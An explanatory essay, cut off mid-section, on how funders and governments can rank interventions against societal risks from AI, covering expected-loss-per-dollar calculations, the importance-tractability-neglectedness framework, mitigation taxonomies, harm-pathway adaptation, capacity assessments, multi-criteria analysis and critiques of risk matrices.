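# How to rank interventions against societal risks from AI

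## What is being ranked and how value is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a society in many ways. Criminals use it to commit fraud, hospitals and banks rely on AI software that sometimes fails, and convincing fakes make true reports harder to believe. Many interventions, meaning deliberate measures to reduce such harm, have been proposed, from safeguards in software to new laws. Governments, companies and philanthropies lack the money, staff and political attention to pursue them all. Ranking interventions means ordering them by how much good each would do for the resources it uses, which is different from ranking the risks themselves by severity.

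### Systemic risk and three kinds of intervention

The UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced AI models. Its early work focused on the models themselves, including how people could misuse them and how they might cause harm by accident. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the institute widened that scope, reasoning that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. Its guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), defines systemic AI safety as the attempt to safeguard societies, and their key infrastructure, from the risks that arise as people deploy AI.

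A systemic risk from AI is a risk of society-wide harm arising from how AI interacts with institutions, markets and infrastructure, as well as from individual models. The European Union's AI Act gives the term a narrower legal meaning, tied to the most capable general-purpose models. Financial instability is one of four priorities in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*. AI agents are programs that act for a user with little supervision. As they make more interconnected decisions in markets, they could increase volatility and contribute to a crash. This could happen even if no single agent is faulty, so testing each agent alone could miss the danger.

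The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the difference between model-focused and systems-focused projects with the example of misinformation. A model-focused project might look for training methods that make a model's output more factual, while a systems-focused one might look for ways to build trust in legitimate content even while AI output is still often unreliable.

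The AI Safety Institute lists three kinds of intervention: infrastructure, regulations and technical innovations. One technical innovation is a tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse to make dangerous sequences. An example of regulation is the law for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, which the UK government promised in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* in October 2024. Infrastructure includes a shared system for reporting incidents, so that people who notice a failure can alert those able to correct it. These kinds overlap. A screening tool prevents little if suppliers are free to ignore it, so the intervention to rank may be the tool together with a rule requiring suppliers to use it.

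Interventions also differ in how widely they apply. Incident reporting is cross-sector, since hospitals, banks and electricity grid operators can all learn from it. A test for AI in hospital triage is system-specific. A cross-sector intervention may prevent a small share of a very large total loss, while a system-specific one may prevent a large share of a small loss. Neither is inherently better, and comparing them requires a common measure.

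### From the size of a risk to the value of a measure

Ranking risks by severity is not enough to decide what to fund, because a severe risk may have no affordable remedy. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives ageing as an example. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its causes. But many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve, which is a major reason not to work on it now. Even so, 80,000 Hours accepts that the problem's size and neglect could outweigh its difficulty.

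The AI Security Institute applies a similar filter. Its societal resilience team looks for risks that could cause serious harm and concentrates on the harms it can "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". According to *Our Research Agenda*, the institute also considers whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solution.

A basic measure of value makes these considerations explicit. It starts with the baseline expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size if nobody makes the intervention. A failure with a one in ten chance of happening each year and a cost of $50bn has a baseline expected loss of $5bn a year. The next quantity is the proportional reduction, the share of that loss the measure would remove if it worked as estimated. Then comes the chance that the measure goes ahead at all, since a parliament may reject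 a bill and companies may decline to join a voluntary scheme. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss avoided, and dividing by cost gives the value per dollar:

value per dollar = (baseline expected loss × proportional reduction × chance that the measure goes ahead) ÷ cost

Each term requires a choice. The baseline is a forecast, and it has to include the defences that people will build anyway. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official manual for appraising public spending and regulation, calls this benchmark "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it on the shortlist alongside the other options. The reduction is easy to overestimate, so *The Green Book* tells officials to correct for optimism bias, the proven tendency of appraisals to be too hopeful, by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates. The cost estimate has to state who bears the cost. A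 law may cost the treasury little and the companies that must comply a great deal, and both sums count as costs to society. If a measure might not be adopted, the right figure is its expected cost, because a campaign for a law costs money whether or not the law passes, while compliance costs arise only if it does.

Three hypothetical interventions show how much the ranking depends on how value is measured. Each is certain to go ahead, so the chance term equals 1, and each cost pays for one year of protection.

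| Measure | Yearly loss | Reduction | Cost | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20bn | 2% | $200m | $400m | $2 |
| B | $5bn | 20% | $250m | $1bn | $4 |
| C | $1bn | 30% | $20m | $300m | $15 |

Ranking by the size of the risk gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by loss avoided gives B, A, C, and ranking by loss avoided per dollar gives C, B, A, the reverse of the first order.

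Ranking by net gain, which is loss avoided minus cost, gives a fourth order, with B first ($750m), then C ($280m) and A ($200m). The UK government has officials calculate both the net gain and the ratio of benefits to costs, because the two serve different purposes. The ratio is the better guide when money is short and a funder can buy part of a measure. With $250m, such a funder would buy all of C and 92% of B and avoid $1.22bn of loss. If each measure is all or nothing, following the ratio gives a worse result. A funder who bought C first could then afford only A, avoiding $700m of loss in total, while B alone would have avoided $1bn.

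The estimates also differ in how far off they can be without changing the conclusion. The manual's test for this is the switching value, the value of an assumption at which an option stops being worth its cost. A is estimated to cut its loss by 2% and breaks even at 1%, so a modest error could make it not worth its cost. C is estimated to cut its loss by 30% and breaks even at 2%, and it stays ahead of B as long as its reduction exceeds 8%.

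Measuring value in dollars is convenient but works poorly for some harms. The UK government treats effects on national security as generally impossible to express in money. Officials can then compare options by the cost of each unit of protection, but only if all the options protect the same thing. They can't use this method to compare a measure that prevents fraud with one that prevents epidemics. Rankings also depend on whose losses count. The manual normally counts only residents of the United Kingdom, while 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, so the two could rank the same measures differently even if they agreed on the facts. Partly for such reasons, British public spending is not decided by ranking benefit-cost ratios. In the *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury, the finance ministry, denies that it allocates funds simply by ranking projects with different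 objectives in this way.

### Marginal value and counterfactual impact

The figures in the table are averages over each budget. A funder with another $1m to spend needs the marginal value, meaning the good that the next unit of money or effort would do. This is usually lower than the average, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Suppose the first $125m spent on B avoids $900m of loss and the other $125m avoids only $100m. B averages $4 per dollar, but the second $125m returns 80 cents per dollar. Spending that $125m on A would avoid more loss, provided A returns $2 per dollar at every level of spending.

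A funder also has to ask whether someone else would have paid. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the funder acts and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective but less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. The AI Security Institute uses the same reasoning to justify government work on mitigations "that may not otherwise happen".

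The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a group of banks would pay for C if the state did not. The state's $20m then has only a 10% chance of changing the outcome, so it avoids an expected $30m of loss, or $1.50 per dollar. C drops from first place to last if nobody else would have paid for A or B. If the state's payment frees the banks to fund another safeguard, some of that safeguard's value is also due to the state's decision. If the baseline already allows for the banks, subtracting their contribution again would count it twice.

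### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

For many proposals nobody can say directly what another dollar would achieve. A common response is to break the question into three parts: importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how far extra resources would advance a solution) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already gets). 80,000 Hours credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and uses the words scale and solvability for importance and tractability. In its quantitative version, which the essay *Against neglectedness* sets out before criticising it, each part is a ratio:

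- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value.

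Measure C illustrates the units. The problem it addresses costs $1bn a year, so each percentage point solved is worth $10m. Suppose people already spend $20m a year on the problem. C then doubles that spending and solves 30% of the problem, so tractability is 0.3 percentage points for each 1% of extra resources. An extra $1m is a 5% increase, so neglectedness is 5% per $1m. The product, $10m × 0.3 × 5, is $15m of avoided loss for each extra $1m, or $15 per dollar, as in the table.

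The standard measure of tractability is the share of a problem's damage that doubling the resources spent on it would remove. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the switch from a qualitative score to this measure. Doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two more points mean ten times the value, and adds the points instead of multiplying the ratios.

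Critics object that the three factors are hard to estimate separately. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the present spending, and p(r) the share of the problem solved at a total spending of r. The value of the next dollar is V × p′(R), where p′ is the slope of the curve. The framework splits that slope into R × p′(R), which is tractability, and 1/R, which is neglectedness. But an analyst who knows the slope doesn't need to split it. If $200m a year already went to C's problem and another $20m would still remove 30% of the loss, neglectedness would be a tenth of its former value and tractability ten times as high, so the value would still be $15 per dollar. An analyst who marked C down for working in a crowded field, but forgot to raise its tractability, would undervalue it. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

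80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. On that assumption, the first extra dollar for C avoids about $22 of loss and the last about $11, with an average of $15. Returns on some interventions don't follow this curve. DNA screening that covers half of all suppliers may achieve little if a malicious buyer can turn to the other half, so most of its value could come when the last few suppliers join. When an intervention has a threshold like this, low spending so far is a poor sign that the next dollar will do much good.

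Scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours concedes that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, outscores global health as a whole because it is one of the parts of that field where extra effort promises most. Someone who wants a problem to look more or less pressing can therefore define it differently, for instance by comparing the most promising part of "AI crime" with other problems left broad. If nobody yet spends anything on a problem, the percentage increase from new spending has no finite value. As a working rule, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1m already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

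Defenders of the framework can accept the algebra and still find the separate estimates useful. 80,000 Hours calls direct comparison sensible where good data on cost-effectiveness exist, and offers the three factors for cases where they don't, such as political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions. Much work on AI falls into those categories. Few people could say what $1m for research on the failures of AI agents would buy, but they might be able to guess roughly what a full solution would be worth, how many people work on the problem now, and whether doubling that number would solve a tenth of it or a hundredth. Separate estimates also show where two people disagree. Within a single cause, they usually disagree about tractability, according to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*.

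This defence is stronger for choosing a field than for choosing a project. 80,000 Hours considers increasing returns more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area. Most interventions on a funder's list are single projects, for which a direct estimate of loss avoided per dollar is better where one is possible. The scores are also coarse. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and regards a gap of three or less as a close call. C beats A by a factor of 7.5, which is less than two points, so their ranking is a close call by this standard.

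## Frameworks that place interventions along the path to harm

A ranking includes only the measures on its list, so whoever draws up the list partly decides the result. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes a public database of 831 mitigations, which it defines as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The mitigations were drawn from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, most of them from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

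### What gets onto the list

The researchers first grouped the mitigations from four documents into a draft taxonomy. They then tried it on more documents and revised it over three rounds to include mitigations that didn't fit. They also tried using language models to help, but the models sometimes invented, merged or left out mitigations, so people made the final decisions. The finished taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories, and covers all but 16 of the mitigations.

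| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

The counts show how often the documents propose a kind of measure, which is a poor guide to its value. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, supply 373 of the entries, or 45%. An agency that splits its advice into many small items adds more entries than one that states the same advice in a paragraph. Some labels also cover several measures. "Red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses,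 can refer to many methods, and experts disagree about who should do it. A funder would have to rank these versions of red teaming separately.

The omissions matter more for ranking measures to protect society. Saeri and colleagues left out documents in other languages and measures for particular sectors or uses, so a test for AI in hospital triage would be missing even if it saved many lives. Their sources mostly address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, and cover less of what regulators, buyers, users and affected communities could do. The researchers also did not assess what the mitigations cost, how well they work or how they affect one another.

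News reports of AI failures reveal another gap. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract people's responses to failures from 9,705 articles in three incident databases. It found responses in 6,893 articles and gave them 23,994 labels, 40% of which fell outside the original 23 subcategories. (The paper's headline figure of 67% is the number of labels outside those subcategories divided by the number inside them.) To cover these responses, the paper added two subcategories and four categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial.

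The first three of those categories contain candidates for a funder's list, such as compensation for victims or a power to suspend a faulty product. Denial protects the company's legal position but does not reduce the harm. Despite the title's question, Popchanovska and colleagues recorded which responses people made, not how well they worked. The news probably also covers lawsuits and product withdrawals more than quiet repairs.

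### The causal chain from a capability to its impact

Sorting measures by type doesn't show which harm each would prevent. Four of the 13 documents behind the database don't link their mitigations to risks at all. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from the harm instead. They divide the path to it into five steps:

1. **Development:** someone creates an AI system with a certain capability.
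2. **Diffusion:** the system becomes available to various users.
3. **Use:** someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, whether or not they intend to.
4. **Initial harm:** the use causes a first harmful event, such as a break-in to a company's computers.
5. **Impact:** further damage follows, measured for instance in lives or money lost.

Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps, changing what AI systems can do or who can use them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes the rest of society to reduce the harm. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation by the step each targets. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes such use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

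Placing interventions along a path to harm requires a specific threat. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, lists 13 categories of risk without ranking them. A category such as "Security" is too broad to have one path to harm, but it includes specific threats that can be followed from start to finish, such as a terrorist group using AI to attack a power grid.

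| Step | What happens | Example of a measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that can find flaws in software | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Capability-modifying |
| Diffusion | The group gains access to the model | Release it in stages and cut off customers who break the rules | Capability-modifying |
| Use | The group uses the model to attack the grid | Agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers | Avoidance |
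| Initial harm | The attack takes the grid offline | Use AI to find and repair the flaws first | Defence |
| Impact | Hospitals lose power and patients die | Install backup power and rehearse restarting the grid | Remedy |

Bernardi and colleagues suggest the first two measures for dangerous capabilities in general and the other three for attacks on infrastructure. Prosecution comes after the attack but appears under avoidance because its main benefit is deterring other attackers.

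A measure's position in the chain does not determine its value. Suppose a group attempts such an attack once every ten years on average, one attempt in five succeeds, and each success causes $50bn of damage. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50bn, or $1bn a year. Halving any one of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage per success would save an expected $500m a year. A funder should therefore choose whichever is cheapest to halve, unless the measures differ in their other effects.

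Interventions along the path to harm usually differ in which threats they cover and whom they protect. A model that refuses harmful requests may prevent many kinds of attack, but it offers no protection against attackers who use a different model. Backup power at a hospital protects only that hospital, but it works whether the grid fails because of AI, an ordinary hacker or a storm. Counting only the AI-related losses that backup power prevents would undervalue it.

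Bernardi and colleagues favour more adaptation for three reasons. First, training is getting cheaper, so rules on developers have to reach ever smaller organisations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 needed an estimated $4.6m or more of computing in 2020, and within two years the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, people who have a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and others can get round them with cleverly worded requests. Third, restrictions also block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses could hinder scientists fighting disease as well as would-be bioterrorists, and a full estimate of the measure's downsides would include that loss.

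These reasons don't make adaptation better in every case. Bernardi and colleagues accept that limits on the most advanced models at any given time may remain feasible, even if limits on a fixed level of capability do not. They also recommend staged release, a capability-modifying measure, because it gives society time to adapt. Adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. If a harm is irreversible, a remedy may come too late to help. The choice depends largely on how long a restriction can hold back a capability and how much society would adapt in that time.

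### Measuring how prepared a country is

A measure that is valuable in one country may add little in another that already has it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to find such differences. They adapted methods that researchers use to study resilience to disasters, and divided a country's condition into three components:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
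- **Coping capacity** covers the resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium to long term, such as training more cybersecurity specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

An assessor cannot observe any of these directly, so they choose measurable indicators instead. For cyberattacks, the share of people who use the internet can indicate reliance on digital services, and how quickly organisations install security updates can indicate part of coping capacity. For chemical and biological attacks, the number of hospital beds per person can indicate the strength of the health system. Gandhi and colleagues cover only these two kinds of risk. They considered adding loss of control over AI, but found it too poorly defined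 to measure.

The results could change the priorities of developers and governments. A developer about to release a model with some ability to carry out cyberattacks might treat that risk as less urgent in a country with strong defences. Where defences are weak, it might test the model more thoroughly and make it refuse more requests. A government could use the results to decide which weakness to address first. If its hospitals were well prepared but most of its agencies neglected basic computer security, extra money might do more good in the agencies.

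Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to a 2021 index, it had no legal requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale. They concluded that Australia might benefit from larger medical stockpiles, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, better security practices in government, and a stronger cybersecurity workforce.

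The trial also showed that the indicators are hard to interpret. Australia was in the top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index for 2024, yet only 15% of its government entities met required cybersecurity practices that year. The framework includes both figures under adaptive capacity but has no weights for combining them. Some indicators are also only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. For example, Gandhi and colleagues used the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to indicate the supply of cybersecurity professionals. They could list possible improvements, but without a definition of adequate resilience or comparable assessments of other countries, they could not judge whether Australia was well prepared overall.

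### Measuring what a company contributes

The country version treats society as the setting into which companies release AI. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues instead examined how a company's decisions affect society's resilience. They focused on AI agents, whose risks they considered well enough defined to assess at the company level.

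Their version has 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, including how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without human approval. Four concern coping, such as the means to halt an agent and repair the harm it has done. The other eight concern adaptation, including public reporting of incidents and attacks by outside testers to find weaknesses.

Simons and colleagues decided which measures their indicators should capture by using the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, a list of recommendations that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2026. The profile marks a group of measures as high priority if it already had that status in the centre's guidance on general-purpose AI, or if it needs extra attention for agents. Simons and colleagues sorted these measures by whether each mainly affected background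 vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention of harm, and then defined indicators to capture them.

The profile contained little on vulnerability or lasting changes to society, so the researchers added indicators of their own. They report adding two, but their mapping shows three with no matching recommendation: how widely agents are used, the supply of AI tools for defence, and controls that let customers govern their own agents. "High priority" here therefore reflects expert judgement, both in choosing the recommendations and in supplementing them, with no estimate of harm avoided per dollar at either stage.

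Simons and colleagues tested the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the passages that matched, and kept 142 excerpts as evidence. Coverage was strong on giving each agent a traceable identity, evaluating what agents can do, and recording their behaviour. It was weak on commitments that might conflict with commercial interests, such as emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed by agents, and incident reporting.

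The number of excerpts is a poor measure of protection. The indicator for repairing harm matched 15 excerpts, among the most of any indicator, but "remediation" in these documents usually meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating a victim. Another 23 excerpts concerned the autonomy Microsoft gives its agents, and more autonomy increases vulnerability. Public documents also can't show whether Microsoft carries out the measures it describes or has unpublished ones. Simons and colleagues therefore present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a verified assessment of the company. It is useful for identifying missing commitments that a regulator or customer could ask about.

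### Comparing shared and specific measures

Gaps often appear in several sectors at once, and they can be filled with one shared measure or several specific ones. Suppose AI failures cost hospitals $4bn a year, banks $3bn and electricity companies $1bn. A shared incident-reporting system that cut each loss by 5% would save $400m a year, while a test for hospital AI that cut the hospitals' loss by 15% would save $600m. In practice, the estimates of sector losses might rest only on expert ratings of how vulnerable each sector is.

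| Measure | Hospitals | Banks | Electricity | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting system | $0.20bn | $0.15bn | $0.05bn | $0.4bn |
| Hospital test | $0.60bn | $0 | $0 | $0.6bn |

The hospital test avoids more loss than the reporting system, even though it protects only one sector, so it is the better purchase if both cost the same. The reporting system avoids more loss per dollar if it costs less than two thirds as much as the test.

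Both totals assume that every organisation that could use the measure does so. If hospitals accounting for half of the sector's losses adopt the test, it avoids $0.3bn, less than a fully adopted reporting system. The two avoid equal losses when the test's uptake is two thirds. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee that level of uptake, as the 15% compliance among Australian government entities shows. At 15% uptake, the hospital test would avoid only $0.09bn.

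Uptake of the shared system could also be low, and its benefit could fall faster than uptake does. A report helps only if one organisation files it and another acts on it. If half of all organisations take part, only a quarter of the possible pairs of sender and receiver are connected. If the benefit is proportional to the number of connected pairs, the system would avoid $0.1bn instead of $0.4bn, and the hospital test would need an uptake of only one sixth to match it. However, the reporting system might uncover a fault that nobody had thought to test for, and a fixed 5% reduction may not capture that benefit.

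Sharing also creates a danger that separate measures avoid. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. In Australia it severely disrupted banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications, with losses of more than A$1bn, according to press reports that Gandhi and colleagues cite. The software was meant to protect its users, but because so many organisations relied on it, one mistake affected them all at once.

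An estimate of a shared measure's value should subtract this risk. If the measure were software running inside all three sectors, with a 2% chance each year of a failure costing $10bn, the expected loss would be $0.2bn a year. That would cancel half of the $0.4bn benefit, and a 4% chance would cancel all of it. Updating the software for a few users at a time would reduce the risk, as would layered defences that don't all depend on the same component. A reporting system that organisations only consult is less dangerous, since hospitals can keep treating patients while it is down.

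### Why a gap is not yet a priority

The reductions of 5% and 15% in that example are invented, and none of these frameworks supplies real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found little concrete evidence on how well resilience-building measures work against risks from AI. It says that education might help with many of these risks, but that its value depends on the harm, how that harm would come about, and the community's circumstances.

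Closing one gap may be far more valuable than closing another that looks equally serious, so comparing them requires an effect size. Suppose Australia raised the share of its government entities that follow required security practices from 15% to 50%, and that all entities would otherwise face similar losses. Total losses would fall by about 15% if the practices cut an entity's losses by 40%, but by only about 1.4% if they cut them by 4%. The indicator would improve by the same amount in both cases. It also doesn't measure cost, so a government could not use it to decide whether to spend its next dollar on security practices or on screening synthetic DNA.

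The frameworks help with the earlier stages of a decision. Tracing the causal chain can reveal measures, such as backup power, that a list written for AI developers leaves out. Capacity assessments can show where a measure is missing, and compliance figures give some idea of likely uptake. An analyst still has to estimate how much loss each measure would prevent and what it would cost.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest obtaining such estimates from models, controlled trials and natural experiments, in which similar groups happen to face different policies. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies that score well on their indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. That comparison could mislead, because a company that runs many agents has more opportunities for failure and probably more safety documents to publish. Researchers would need to adjust for how many agents each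 company runs and what it allows them to do.

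## Ways to score, compare and combine interventions

Often nobody can estimate in money how much loss a measure would prevent, so funders tend to score each measure on criteria such as impact and feasibility and take a weighted average. Suppose measure X scores 5 out of 5 for impact and 2 for feasibility, while Y scores 3 and 5. With equal weights, Y wins by 4.0 to 3.5. If impact gets 70% of the weight, X wins by 4.1 to 3.6. They tie at 60%, so people who agree on every score can still disagree about the winner if they weight impact differently.

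### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a stricter way of scoring and weighting. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, gives the standard formula:

overall value = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + (w₃ × v₃) + …

Each v is an option's score on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. A supplement to the government's appraisal manual, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, divides the work into five steps:

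1. Agree on criteria that cover everything important about the options without overlapping.
2. Score the options on each criterion, giving the best 100 and the worst 0.
3. Bring the participants together to settle disagreements over the scores.
4. Weight the criteria and calculate each option's total.
5. Change the weights and disputed scores to see whether the order changes.

The Government Analysis Function separates two kinds of judgement in this process. Subject experts judge how well each option performs, using evidence where they can, and the people responsible for the decision judge how much that performance matters.

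Setting the weights is the hardest part. Officials should use swing weighting, which means asking how much the difference between the worst and best option on each criterion matters. A common mistake is to ask which criterion is most important in general. Preventing deaths may be a funder's main goal, but if every test for hospital AI on its list would prevent about 90 deaths a year, that criterion can't help it choose between them. For X and Y, a 70% weight on impact makes sense only if going from the bottom of the impact scale to the top is worth about 2.3 times as much as the same change in feasibility.

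In an example in the supplement, changing the weights changes which option ranks first. The original weights on the four criteria are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, and the revised ones are 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Original total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |

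A disputed score can matter as much as a disputed weight. Earlier in the same example, option C scores 40 instead of 80 on the first criterion. With that lower score, C would lose to A under both sets of weights, by 68.5 to 85 and by 75 to 82.5.

Adding scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on an option's scores on the others. The Government Analysis Function advises officials to watch for participants who answer "it depends" when asked for a preference. Adding impact and feasibility is doubtful for a similar reason, since a measure with no chance of going ahead is worthless however large its impact would be. Suppose each point of impact stands for $100m of loss avoided and each point of feasibility for a 20% chance that the measure goes ahead. X then avoids an expected $200m ($500m × 40%) and Y avoids $300m ($300m × 100%), yet the 70/30 weighting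 ranks X higher. A funder who can make such estimates should multiply them, as in the basic measure of expected loss avoided.

Scores from 0 to 100 also can't be divided by cost in the usual way. If three measures avoid $500m, $400m and $300m of loss, they score 100, 50 and 0, even though the third does plenty of good. The Government Analysis Function therefore keeps cost out of the criteria and asks decision-makers whether each increase in benefit is worth the extra cost. When decision-makers can choose several measures, it requires a scale on which zero means a measure is not worth any investment.

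The UK government accepts MCDA for cutting a long list of options to a short one, but requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final comparison. It recommends against simple weighting and scoring, like the method at the start of this section, because the weights lack an objective basis. Swing weighting still relies on value judgements, but it makes people state the trade-offs they are making.

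### Risk matrices and their critics

Many organisations use an even simpler tool, the risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a priority level such as low, medium or high in each cell. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring risks in AI systems, similarly multiplies a likelihood score from 0 to 5 by an impact score from 0 to 5, and then adjusts the result. The likelihood score depends on how a type of failure ranks by number of reports in an incident database, and the top quarter get a 5. A type with 1,000 reports could therefore get the same score as one with 100.

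In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Three invented risks illustrate two of the problems. In this example, "unlikely" means a yearly chance of 1–10%, "likely" means anything higher, and "major" means a loss of $1bn–$10bn.

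| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breach | 2% | $2bn | $40m | Unlikely, major |
| Grid failure | 9% | $9bn | $810m | Unlikely, major |
| Payment fraud | 11% | $2bn | $220m | Likely, major |

The privacy breach and the grid failure fall in the same cell, although one has 20 times the expected loss of the other. Payment fraud gets a higher rating than the grid failure but has only about a quarter of its expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this second error risk inversion, and illustrates it with fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. Clear definitions of each band don't prevent it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives each likelihood band exact limits, but the upper limit is ten times the lower one, so two events in the same band can differ almost tenfold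 in likelihood.

Ratings of AI risks can also bunch together when no matrix is used. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in which the median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", although the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the more frequent risks are less severe. For example, a matrix might rate a risk "medium" if its yearly chance exceeds 50% or its loss exceeds $5bn, and "low" otherwise. A 70% chance of losing $0.5bn and a 5% chance of losing $7bn would both count as medium, with an expected loss of $350m each. A 40% chance of losing $4bn would count as low, even though its expected loss is $1.6bn.

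Matrices are even less suited to ranking interventions. If a failure would cost $5bn, cutting its yearly chance from 8% to 4% avoids an expected loss of $200m a year, but the risk stays in the "unlikely" band. Cutting the yearly chance of another $5bn failure from 11% to 9% avoids only $100m a year, but moves the risk from "likely" to "unlikely". A manager who wants to show progress on the matrix would choose the second intervention. Cox concludes that organisations can't allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories.

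Defenders accept many of these points but value matrices for other reasons. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that they keep a workshop on track and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to focus attention on the most significant issues. Talbot also objects that critics test badly defined matrices apart from the information people put into them, and in a 2023 article he accuses many critics of confusing a flawed method with a flawed tool.

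Better information would reduce some of the errors, especially where users interpret "likely" or "major" differently, but it would not fix the ratings in the table above, where every chance and loss is already known exactly. The claim that matrices lead to better discussions is plausible but poorly tested. A review published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, found no scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk, although several international standards recommend them. A team can still use a matrix to open a meeting, provided it writes down the estimates behind each rating and ranks measures by those estimates.

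### Choosing when nobody trusts the forecast

Expected values require probabilities, and sometimes nobody has reliable ones. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that planners have good reason to doubt that they can anticipate technological, economic and social change. Uncertainty is called deep when experts don't know or can't agree on how likely the possible futures are, how the system works or how to value the results.

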